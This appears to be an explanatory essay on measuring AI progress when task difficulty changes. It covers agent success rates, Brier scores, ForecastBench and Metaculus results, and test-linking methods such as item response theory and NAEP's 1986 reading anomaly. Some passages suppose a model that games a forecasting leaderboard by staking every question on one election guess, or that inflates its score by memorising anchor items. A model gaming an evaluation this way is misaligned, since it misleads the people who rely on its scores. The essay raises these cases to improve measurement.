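The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described how .400 batting averages disappeared from baseball while the players got better. A batting average is the share of a batter's official attempts that end in a hit, so .400 means 40%. Several players reached .400 over a season in the early twentieth century, but when Gould published *Full House* in 1996, nobody in the American or National League had done it since Ted Williams in 1941. Many fans concluded that batters had got worse.

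Gould argued the opposite. Batters had improved, but so had the pitchers and fielders they faced, and the league average stayed at about .260. When one side got too far ahead, officials changed the rules. After pitchers dominated the 1968 season, for example, the leagues lowered the pitcher's mound. Meanwhile, the best players were already close to the limits of human ability and the rest were catching up, so outstanding players no longer stood as far above the average.

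If batting averages follow a bell curve around .260 with a standard deviation of .040, about one player in 4,300 will hit .400. If the standard deviation falls to .030, about one in 650,000 will. Averages of .400 almost disappear, although the overall average hasn't changed and every player may be better than before.

A win rate on Chatbot Arena resembles a batting average, because both depend on opponents who also improve. LiveBench's maintainers choose tasks that the best models can solve 30% to 70% of the time, much as baseball officials adjust the rules to keep batters and pitchers in balance. The comparison doesn't fit a fixed benchmark, because its questions don't get harder as models improve.

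Gould's explanation also relies on a limit to human ability that squeezes the best players together. AI models have no known limit of this kind, and one company's model can pull far ahead of the others. If record scores stop appearing on an AI benchmark, testers would need to show that the gaps between models have shrunk before they could apply Gould's explanation.

A batting average can stay constant whether batters and pitchers both improve or neither does. Gould couldn't send a batter from 1920 to face modern pitchers, so he relied on indirect evidence from the shrinking differences between players, better fielding, and sports where athletes race against the clock. AI testers can often settle the question by running the old model against the new one.

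### Users who hand over harder work

People who use AI agents at work choose how hard the agents' tasks are. If they always assign tasks that an agent has an even chance of finishing, the tasks will get harder as agents improve, but the success rate will stay at 50%.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seem to be asking for longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual users had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than an hour. The share for tasks of more than eight hours was 25.6%, and it had grown faster since December than the shares for other task lengths. A language model estimated these lengths from transcripts, and OpenAI describes them as "directional rather than exact". Some of the growth may come from people using Codex more often, since making more requests raises the chance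 that at least one is for a long task.

OpenAI has also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them, using a method described in its September report *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier assesses whether the agent succeeded. The company groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. The charts omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

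In November the company published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
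| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If the tasks in each group had stayed equally hard, agents would have gained about 1.0 unit of capability on the shorter tasks and 1.3 on the longer ones. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. OpenAI had also updated its method, so these figures are hard to compare with those from September.

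Changes in what people delegate can bias the figures in either direction. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, and better choices would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

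### What grouping by task length corrects

Grouping tasks by length prevents a shift towards longer tasks from hiding progress. If all of the researchers' requests had been for two-to-four-hour tasks in March and four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the overall success rate would have risen only from 23% to 35%, even though the rates within the two groups rose by 23 and 22 points.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Between August and mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If a group of two-to-four-hour tasks were split evenly between these two kinds, and these rates applied, agents would succeed at 52% of them. The same agents, with no change in ability, would succeed at 63% if monitoring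 tasks made up 70% of the group and at 41% if they made up 30%.

At these rates, a change in the mix of tasks could explain the whole rise from 23% to 46% only if monitoring had replaced coding in about 43% of the group's tasks. That would be a large shift in seven months, so the agents probably improved. It is harder to say by how much, because researchers can also pick easier tasks of each kind or learn to describe them more clearly.

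Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can also distort success rates. If success is harder to judge on difficult tasks, the remaining tasks will be easier on average than the full set. If a better classifier then began to include more of the difficult tasks, the success rate could stay flat even as agents improved.

The November figures also depend on how often people step in. In the six months before the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI reports that by October, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone watching four agents may let each work alone for longer. Some tasks that would have been assisted successes would then become unassisted ones, and others would become failures.

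Researchers are also giving the agents more computing power. Measured at list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose by 62% between September and October. If some of the increase went into longer attempts at each task, the conditions changed as well as the agents.

These problems matter for arguments that use company data to dispute the pace of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines time horizons by how long a human expert would need for a task. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam inferred were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would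 predict.

The gap is good evidence that agents are less reliable on the tasks researchers give them than on tidy benchmark tasks. It is weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving, because if the tasks researchers delegate get harder each month but stay the same length, the internal horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' capability.

OpenAI could estimate this effect by giving a saved copy of the March agent a sample of October's requests. If the March agent succeeded at fewer than 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, that would mean the requests had become harder and the published figures understate the progress. The company could also test agents on a random sample of all the work its researchers do, so that the success rate would not depend on which tasks people choose to delegate.

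## Forecasting scores when the world becomes harder to predict

Users choose which tasks to give an AI agent, but nobody controls how hard future events are to predict. A model that forecasts elections, share prices or wars can improve for a year and still make errors as large as before if that year's events were harder to predict. Meteorologists faced this problem long before AI researchers, and AI forecasting benchmarks now use methods similar to theirs.

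### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

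Even a forecaster who knows the exact chances can't get the average score down to zero. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the forecaster says 10%. The squared error is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one time in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For an event with chance p, the average is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. If the questions changed from 10% events to coin tosses, the same forecaster's average score would rise from 0.09 to 0.25.

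In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. His method puts all the occasions with the same forecast into one group and checks how often the event happened in each group:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all occasions on which the event happened. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and b, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely occasions from unlikely ones. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and its share, so low reliability is good, despite the name. Reliability is zero if it rains on exactly 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast.

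Suppose it rains in a town on 20% of days. A forecaster says 0% on half the days and 40% on the rest, and is right about both chances. The next year it rains on 40% of days. The forecaster says 0% on three days in ten, 40% on five and 100% on two, and is right again:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.12 |
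| Skill score | 25% | 50% |

The skill score measures improvement over a simple reference forecast and equals 1 − (forecaster's error / reference's error). The reference here always forecasts the year's overall share of rainy days, so its error equals the uncertainty. The forecaster's error stays at 0.12 while the reference's rises from 0.16 to 0.24. The skill score therefore doubles, from 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 25% to 1 − 0.12/0.24 = 50%.

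The higher skill score is evidence of better forecasting only if the reference's error measures difficulty well. Suppose the second year's forecasts had instead covered a desert town, where it rains on 10% of days, and a rainforest town, where it rains on 70%. The overall share would still be 40%, and the reference would still score 0.24. But someone who always forecast each town's own average would score 0.15. Against that better reference, an error of 0.12 gives a skill score of 20%, lower than in the first year. The meteorologists Thomas Hamill and Josip Juras warned about this effect in 2006.

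The problem is worse in forecasting tournaments, which mix many kinds of events. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that decompositions like Murphy's generally assume repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain. On mixed questions, even the wording can change the uncertainty. If every question asks about a different event with a 10% chance, a perfect forecaster and the reference both score 0.09, so the skill score is zero. If the organizers reword half the questions to ask whether the event will *not* happen, the share of "yes" outcomes becomes 50% and the reference scores 0.25. The skill score rises to 64%, though the events are as predictable as before.

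### How weather services allow for difficult weather

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a new set of storms every year, and some seasons bring more erratic storms than others. To account for how hard a season was, it compares its forecasts with those of a simple statistical model called CLIPER5. This model predicts a storm's path from its position, recent motion, strength and the date, based on how earlier storms moved, and uses no information about the surrounding winds. The center's track skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than CLIPER5's. If the center's average error stayed at 100 miles for two seasons while CLIPER5's rose from 200 to 300, the center's skill would rise from 50% to 67%.

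CLIPER5's errors show only how hard storms are for a simple method to predict. A strong, steady wind may push a storm in an unusual direction, which CLIPER5 would predict poorly but a modern weather model would not. A season with many such storms would raise the center's skill score even if its methods hadn't improved.

As a more demanding reference, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a fixed version of its forecasting system, dating from 2016, on both past and current weather, and compares the results with those of its live system. If the fixed version's errors grow from one winter to the next, the weather was probably harder to predict, and a live system whose errors stayed the same over those winters has improved. The fixed version can still benefit from new satellites and other better observations, so a drop in its errors doesn't always mean the weather was easier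 to predict.

An old language model is a less stable reference because its knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions about the news fell by 21.5% over four years. Access to recent news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. If a frozen model does worse this year than last, the events may have been harder to predict, or the model may have known less about them.

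Testing a new model on old questions is no easier, because its training data may include the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that date limits on web searches don't fully solve this. Their search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

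The choice of question can also give away the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 asked a model whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could already know the answer only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset gave away their answers in this way.

### What a record of predictions shows about the predictor

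A single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, so judging a forecaster requires a longer record. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that the judgment should depend only on the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed, not on the forecaster's method or what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. He called this the prequential principle, combining "predictive" and "sequential".

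This makes it possible to judge a person, a weather model and a language model in the same way, without knowing how any of them works. It also doesn't require knowing the true chances of events, which nobody can observe. A forecaster who scores 0.25 can't excuse the score just by claiming that the events were coin tosses. But if other good forecasters also did badly on the same events, their record supports that claim. Difficulty is therefore relative to the information and methods that forecasters have. Events that looked like coin tosses turn out to have been predictable if a later model scores 0.05 on similar events with the same information.

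One objection to the principle is that a lucky forecaster gets the same mark as a knowledgeable one. Paleka and colleagues describe how a model could exploit this. Many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so hundreds of questions can test little more than one prediction. A model that picked a winner in 2023 and answered every question accordingly would have had about a 50% chance of an excellent record, and a better chance of topping a leaderboard than a model that gave honest probabilities.

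Dawid gave a partial answer in 1985. He proved that any two forecasting methods that a computer could carry out must eventually agree if their probabilities match the observed frequencies on every subset of occasions that a computable rule could pick out in advance. But agreement may take a very long time, and weaker tests are easy to pass. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can make forecasts match frequencies in the long run by partly randomizing them. Such a forecaster would have good reliability in Murphy's sense, but might have no resolution.

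The principle covers only the forecasts already made, but a claim about capability also concerns forecasts on other questions, so it requires deciding which past questions resemble the new ones. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. A forecaster could estimate a prime minister's chance of leaving office this year from the record of all prime ministers, of those who lead coalitions, or of those in their third year in power. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem.

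With skill scores, the choice of reference class can determine whether a forecaster seems to have improved, as with the desert and the rainforest. Choosing the class before the outcomes are known at least stops people from picking the most flattering one. We also have to choose which past questions to judge a forecaster by, because someone with a good record of predicting share prices a month ahead may or may not be good at predicting wars a year ahead.

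Forecasts can also change the events they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank would fail could make it fail, because depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A warning can instead make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a city has an 80% chance of a large outbreak if nobody publishes a forecast, and people respond to a published forecast by taking precautions that reduce the chance by six percentage points for every ten points in the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 80% would reduce the chance to 32%, making the forecast far too high. Only a forecast of 50% would be correct once published, because it would lower the chance by 30 points, to 50%.

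Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. In the example, a forecaster who kept a forecast of 80% secret would have an expected Brier score of 0.16, while one who published the correct 50% would have a worse score, 0.25, even though the published warning was useful. Tournament organizers can avoid this by keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome is known.

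### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench is a rolling benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. All its questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2024), where superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions.

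A new round of 500 yes-or-no questions appears every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

The superforecasters made their only forecasts in July 2024, and later models answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a way to compare them, using a separate adjustment for each type of question.

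For market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's squared error from the model's. Suppose the market gives an event a 30% chance, a model gives it 40%, and it happens. The model's error is 0.36 and the market's is 0.49, so the model's adjusted score is −0.13, better than the market's score of zero. On an easier question, where the market gives 80%, the model gives 70%, and the event happens, the model's raw error is only 0.09, but its adjusted score is 0.05, worse than the market's.

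For dataset questions, the benchmark uses two-way fixed effects, a form of linking that treats each error as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question, and noise. If models that take two rounds have errors 0.03 higher in the second, the method attributes the increase to harder questions and subtracts 0.03 from the error of a new model that took only the second round. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them depends entirely on models that came in between.

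The market adjustment works best if everyone finds the same questions hard. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, finds that this is only partly true. When the market's error on a question was higher by 0.03, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.02, so subtracting the full 0.03 makes an average forecaster look better on hard questions. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The market may also become more accurate over time, which would hide some of a model's progress.

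### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the benchmark adopted a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. At the launch, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. These scores measure how close the forecasts were to the outcomes, not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but scores only 51%.

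On a single question, the index rewards exaggerated forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58%, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70%. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected their post after readers pointed this out. The incentive almost disappears over many questions, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before converting the average to the index.

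The choice of scale also affected when AI was projected to match superforecasters. A straight line through past Brier scores gave March 2027, and a line through the same results on the new scale gave May 2027.

A more serious problem is that index values from different dates aren't comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score hadn't changed. Before converting adjusted scores to the index, the benchmark adds back the market's average error across all questions. That average had risen by 37% because the newer questions were harder for the market.

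A model that scored 78 in April and a successor that scored 78 in August would therefore look equally good, but by Dominus's figures the successor's adjusted score would be about 0.02 better. That is more than a year's progress on market questions at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated in 2025. The adjusted scores, or the gaps between forecasters on the same date, measure progress better.

### Models level with superforecasters

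In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The large gap of 2024 has clearly gone, although these results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

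Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary ranking using only dataset questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison because the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, although research shows that they do better in teams. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results had made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model's forecast with a group's median. Cassi's system avoids that problem because it combines several models.

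### Copying the market price

Models on ForecastBench's main leaderboard have access to each market question's price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment complained that the institute's July announcement did not mention copying, so readers couldn't tell whether the top systems were forecasting independently.

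Bastani and colleagues had earlier reported that, on market questions, models that didn't see the prices improved by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the main leaderboard. So copying probably made progress look slower, because a model that copies the price can't do better than the price, however capable it becomes.

Dominus calculated that simply copying the price from the prompt would have given an index of 70.9 in August 2026. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than that, and the superforecasters 4.7 points more. Copying alone therefore can't explain Cassi's result, though the system may start from a price and adjust it. The superforecasters could do this too, because they saw the same kind of price.

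Of 527 entries, 442 had significantly larger errors than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was hard to beat because it was ten days newer than the one in the prompts. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat it on average, but neither lead was statistically significant after correction for the number of entries tested.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus Research, finds that across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the information leading models added to the market price stayed near zero and didn't increase with scale. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much in their one round. By this measure, the models plateaued even though their scores improved. The result covers general models, not specialized systems such as Cassi's. It doesn't contradict the faster progress of models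 that couldn't see the prices, because those models may have been learning information that the prices already reflected.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, while superforecasters did better. According to one of its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

### Narrow questions

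Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the benchmark favours AI. Its dataset questions have long histories and clear base rates, and developers now know where the questions come from. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients more often ask about new situations with little data, and want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values.

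Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute agrees that yes-or-no questions cover only part of forecasting, and it planned to update the dataset questions and add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but asks how far this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

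### Six Metaculus comparisons with professionals

Metaculus has professionals and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions in each tournament, so it doesn't need to adjust for different sets of questions. It combines the forecasts of about ten professionals and, in most tournaments, those of the ten best bots. It chooses these bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. If the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

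100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus gives the results up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest:

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
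|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (estimated from the reported p-value) |

At the end of 2024, Metaculus reported that the bots were closing the gap, although the change was not statistically significant. The gap grew in the next two tournaments. This was surprising because the underlying models had improved. The best of Metaculus's own bots used GPT-4o in the first tournament and o3, a much stronger reasoning model, in the fourth.

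Chance is one explanation for the fall from −11.3 to −20.0, which is only about 1.3 standard errors. A change that large would happen by chance about one time in five. Metaculus noted that the bots' true level might have been −15 in all four tournaments.

The mix of questions also changed in early 2025, when Metaculus added multiple-choice questions and questions with numerical answers. The bots did worse on both. On yes-or-no questions alone, they scored −14.8 in the fourth tournament, so most of the apparent decline since the first tournament came from the new types of question.

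The improvement by spring 2026 is almost 19 points, or about four standard errors, which is too large to be chance. Better models explain only part of it. Metaculus's own bots use a simple, largely unchanged prompt, and the best of them fell from second place among all bots in the fourth tournament to 18th in spring 2026. Other developers had built better software for searching and for combining forecasts.

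Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap, because both teams give nearly certain forecasts when the answer is obvious. But bots have done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

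The change from −1.25 to −0.26 in summer 2026 could easily have been due to chance. Individual bots gained more ground on the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but by summer only four did.

The professionals may be improving too, since they can use AI. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If professionals now get similar help, the bots' scores against them understate how much the bots have improved since 2024.

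## Linking different tests through shared questions and models

ForecastBench can compare GPT-4.5 with superforecasters, even though they answered different questions, because other models link the two sets of questions. Testers can link any two tests this way if the tests share questions or test-takers. The methods come from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that models the chance that a person will answer a question correctly. The Rasch model is one of its simplest versions.

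### Estimating capability and difficulty together

A computer starts with a guess for each model's capability and each item's difficulty, calculates the scores these guesses imply, and compares them with the actual scores. It then adjusts the guesses until it can't improve the match. Capability and difficulty must be estimated together because evidence of a model's capability depends on how hard the items it solves are, and evidence of an item's difficulty depends on how capable the models that fail it are.

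Because scores depend only on the gaps between capabilities and difficulties, testers also have to fix at least one quantity, as surveyors do when they set sea level to zero. One fixed quantity is enough only if overlaps connect all the data. If older models took only the old test, newer models took only the new one, and the tests share no questions, the scores can't place both sets of results on a common scale, because adding five units to every capability and difficulty in the newer set would fit the scores just as well. Testers would have to assume either that the two tests are equally hard or that the two groups of models are equally capable.

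Shared items remove the need for either assumption. Suppose two models take different versions of a test, and each scores 70% on the items unique to its version. Both versions also contain the same anchor items, all equally hard, on which the first model scores 60% and the second 80%. The natural logarithm of the odds of success gives the gap between capability and difficulty. On the anchor items, this gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the first model and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the second, so the second model is 0.98 units more capable.

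A score of 70% means that a model is 0.85 units above the difficulty of the items. With the anchor items at zero, the first model's own items have a difficulty of 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, and the second model's have a difficulty of 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. The second set is harder by 0.98 units, exactly the amount by which the second model is better. The estimates also predict how each model would do on the other's items:

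| | First model's items (difficulty −0.44) | Second model's items (difficulty 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| First model (capability 0.41) | 70% | 47% |
| Second model (capability 1.39) | 86% | 70% |

The conclusion depends on the anchor items, so there must be enough of them. With 20, the standard error of the 0.98 estimate is about 0.72, and the two models could easily be equally capable. With 200, the standard error falls to about 0.23.

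The anchor items must also stay secret. If the second model is no better than the first but has memorized half of the anchor items, it gets that half right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 80%. The calculation would again show a gain of 0.98 units and make the model's own items appear harder, although neither is true. Results for individual items would reveal the mistake, because the model would solve half of the anchor items every time and the others no more often than the first model did.

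### The reading scores of 1986

Anchor items can fail even if their text stays the same and nobody has leaked them. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986, the estimated reading performance of 17-year-olds fell so far below the 1984 level that the result was not credible (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Nine-year-olds' performance fell less, and 13-year-olds' improved slightly.

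*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports why officials doubted the fall. The 13-year-olds' results and those in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar drop on their own reading tests. NAEP held back the results and looked for a cause, including whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a testing day had affected pupils' scores. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the way NAEP gave the test, but couldn't tell from the existing data how much those changes had affected the scores.

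NAEP had reused questions from 1984, but many appeared at a different point in the booklet and next to different questions. An expert panel led by Haertel noted that pupils had also taken the test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more questions about their background. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils most, and that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high.

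One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the decline was real. She pointed to changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics, that may have harmed nine-year-olds who were already struggling. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. This was reasonable, but it rested on what seemed plausible, and assessors who dismiss every surprising fall would also miss a real one.

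NAEP settled most of the dispute with an experiment. In 1988 it gave the 1984 version of the test to one group of pupils and the 1986 version to another, which testers call a bridge study. Both groups came from the same population, so any difference between their results beyond chance must have come from the test.

The bridge study showed that most of the fall had come from changes to the test. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that, by the new estimates, reading declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. So Chall was right that there had been some decline. Before the correction, the 13-year-olds' scores had appeared to rise slightly.

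The study measured the combined effect of the changes better than it separated their individual effects. Its report concluded that the probable cause was asking the old questions in a new context. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes many very small effects, none of which could have caused the fall alone. Almost three decades after the panel's work, Haertel thought the reasons might never be fully understood.

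The best-known line of the report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), is "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which is usually credited to Albert Beaton. The report recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

NAEP also became more careful about context. *Context Effects*, a page in NAEP's technical documentation, explains that questions stay together in fixed blocks, and that those used to measure change should appear in identical booklets with identical time limits. Where possible, NAEP links two tests by giving them to random samples of the same population, because this method doesn't require a question to work the same way in both tests.

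AI testers can also link two tests by giving both to the same model. The National Research Council warns that when people take both tests, tiredness can lower their scores on the second, and questions on the first can give away answers to the second. A frozen model that starts afresh on every question has neither problem. Shared models are therefore often better links than shared questions, as long as the test conditions match and neither test has leaked into the model's training data. The correction of Chatbot Arena votes also relied on unchanged models as a link.

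### When anchors age

No test can follow Beaton's rule forever, because questions go out of date. NAEP's mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds in 1970 included calculating with a slide rule, and its reading objectives mentioned library card catalogues. A later generation could do worse on such questions without being worse at mathematics or reading. In 2004 NAEP's governing board suspended the long-term trend in science, mainly because much of the content was badly out of date.

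Testers can check whether individual questions have started to work differently over time. Haertel notes that in 1994, three of the 195 reading questions in NAEP's long-term trend seemed to have done so, so the analysts treated them as new questions and estimated their difficulty again. This check works only while most of the anchor items remain stable. If they all became easier together, the pupils would appear more capable.

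A link between two tests can also go out of date because people prepare for only one of them. In Kentucky and North Carolina, pupils' scores rose somewhat more on the state's own test than on NAEP. The National Research Council explains that teaching had moved closer to what the state tests measured, which in effect made those tests easier each year. Schools had no such reason to prepare for NAEP, so an older formula for converting state scores into NAEP scores would have overestimated pupils' NAEP results.

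AI developers have reasons to train for well-known benchmarks. If older models that score 60% on a famous benchmark tend to score 40% on an obscure one, a new model trained for the famous one may reach 60% on it but score below 40% on the other. Its score on the famous benchmark would then overstate its general progress.

Even a good link between tests may not last long. In the early 1970s, the US government spent $1 million linking eight commercial reading tests, with 200,000 pupils in one phase. The National Research Council calls the study a model of its kind, but it was obsolete by the time it came out, largely because the tests had changed. Popular AI benchmarks change faster than those school tests did.

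### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Different AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models have taken several of them. Ho and colleagues used this overlap to put models and benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method treats each benchmark as if it were a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

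The slope is a property of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50% whatever the slope. One more unit of capability would raise its score to 62% if the slope is 0.5, to 73% if it is 1 and to 88% if it is 2. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are close together in difficulty, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

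The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and the rest from outside sources, whose settings often varied. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

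Because the model includes slopes, the researchers had to fix a second quantity. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so the data can't determine the size of a unit. The researchers therefore set the WinoGrande benchmark's slope to 1, as well as setting its difficulty to zero. For the public index, which has no maximum, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

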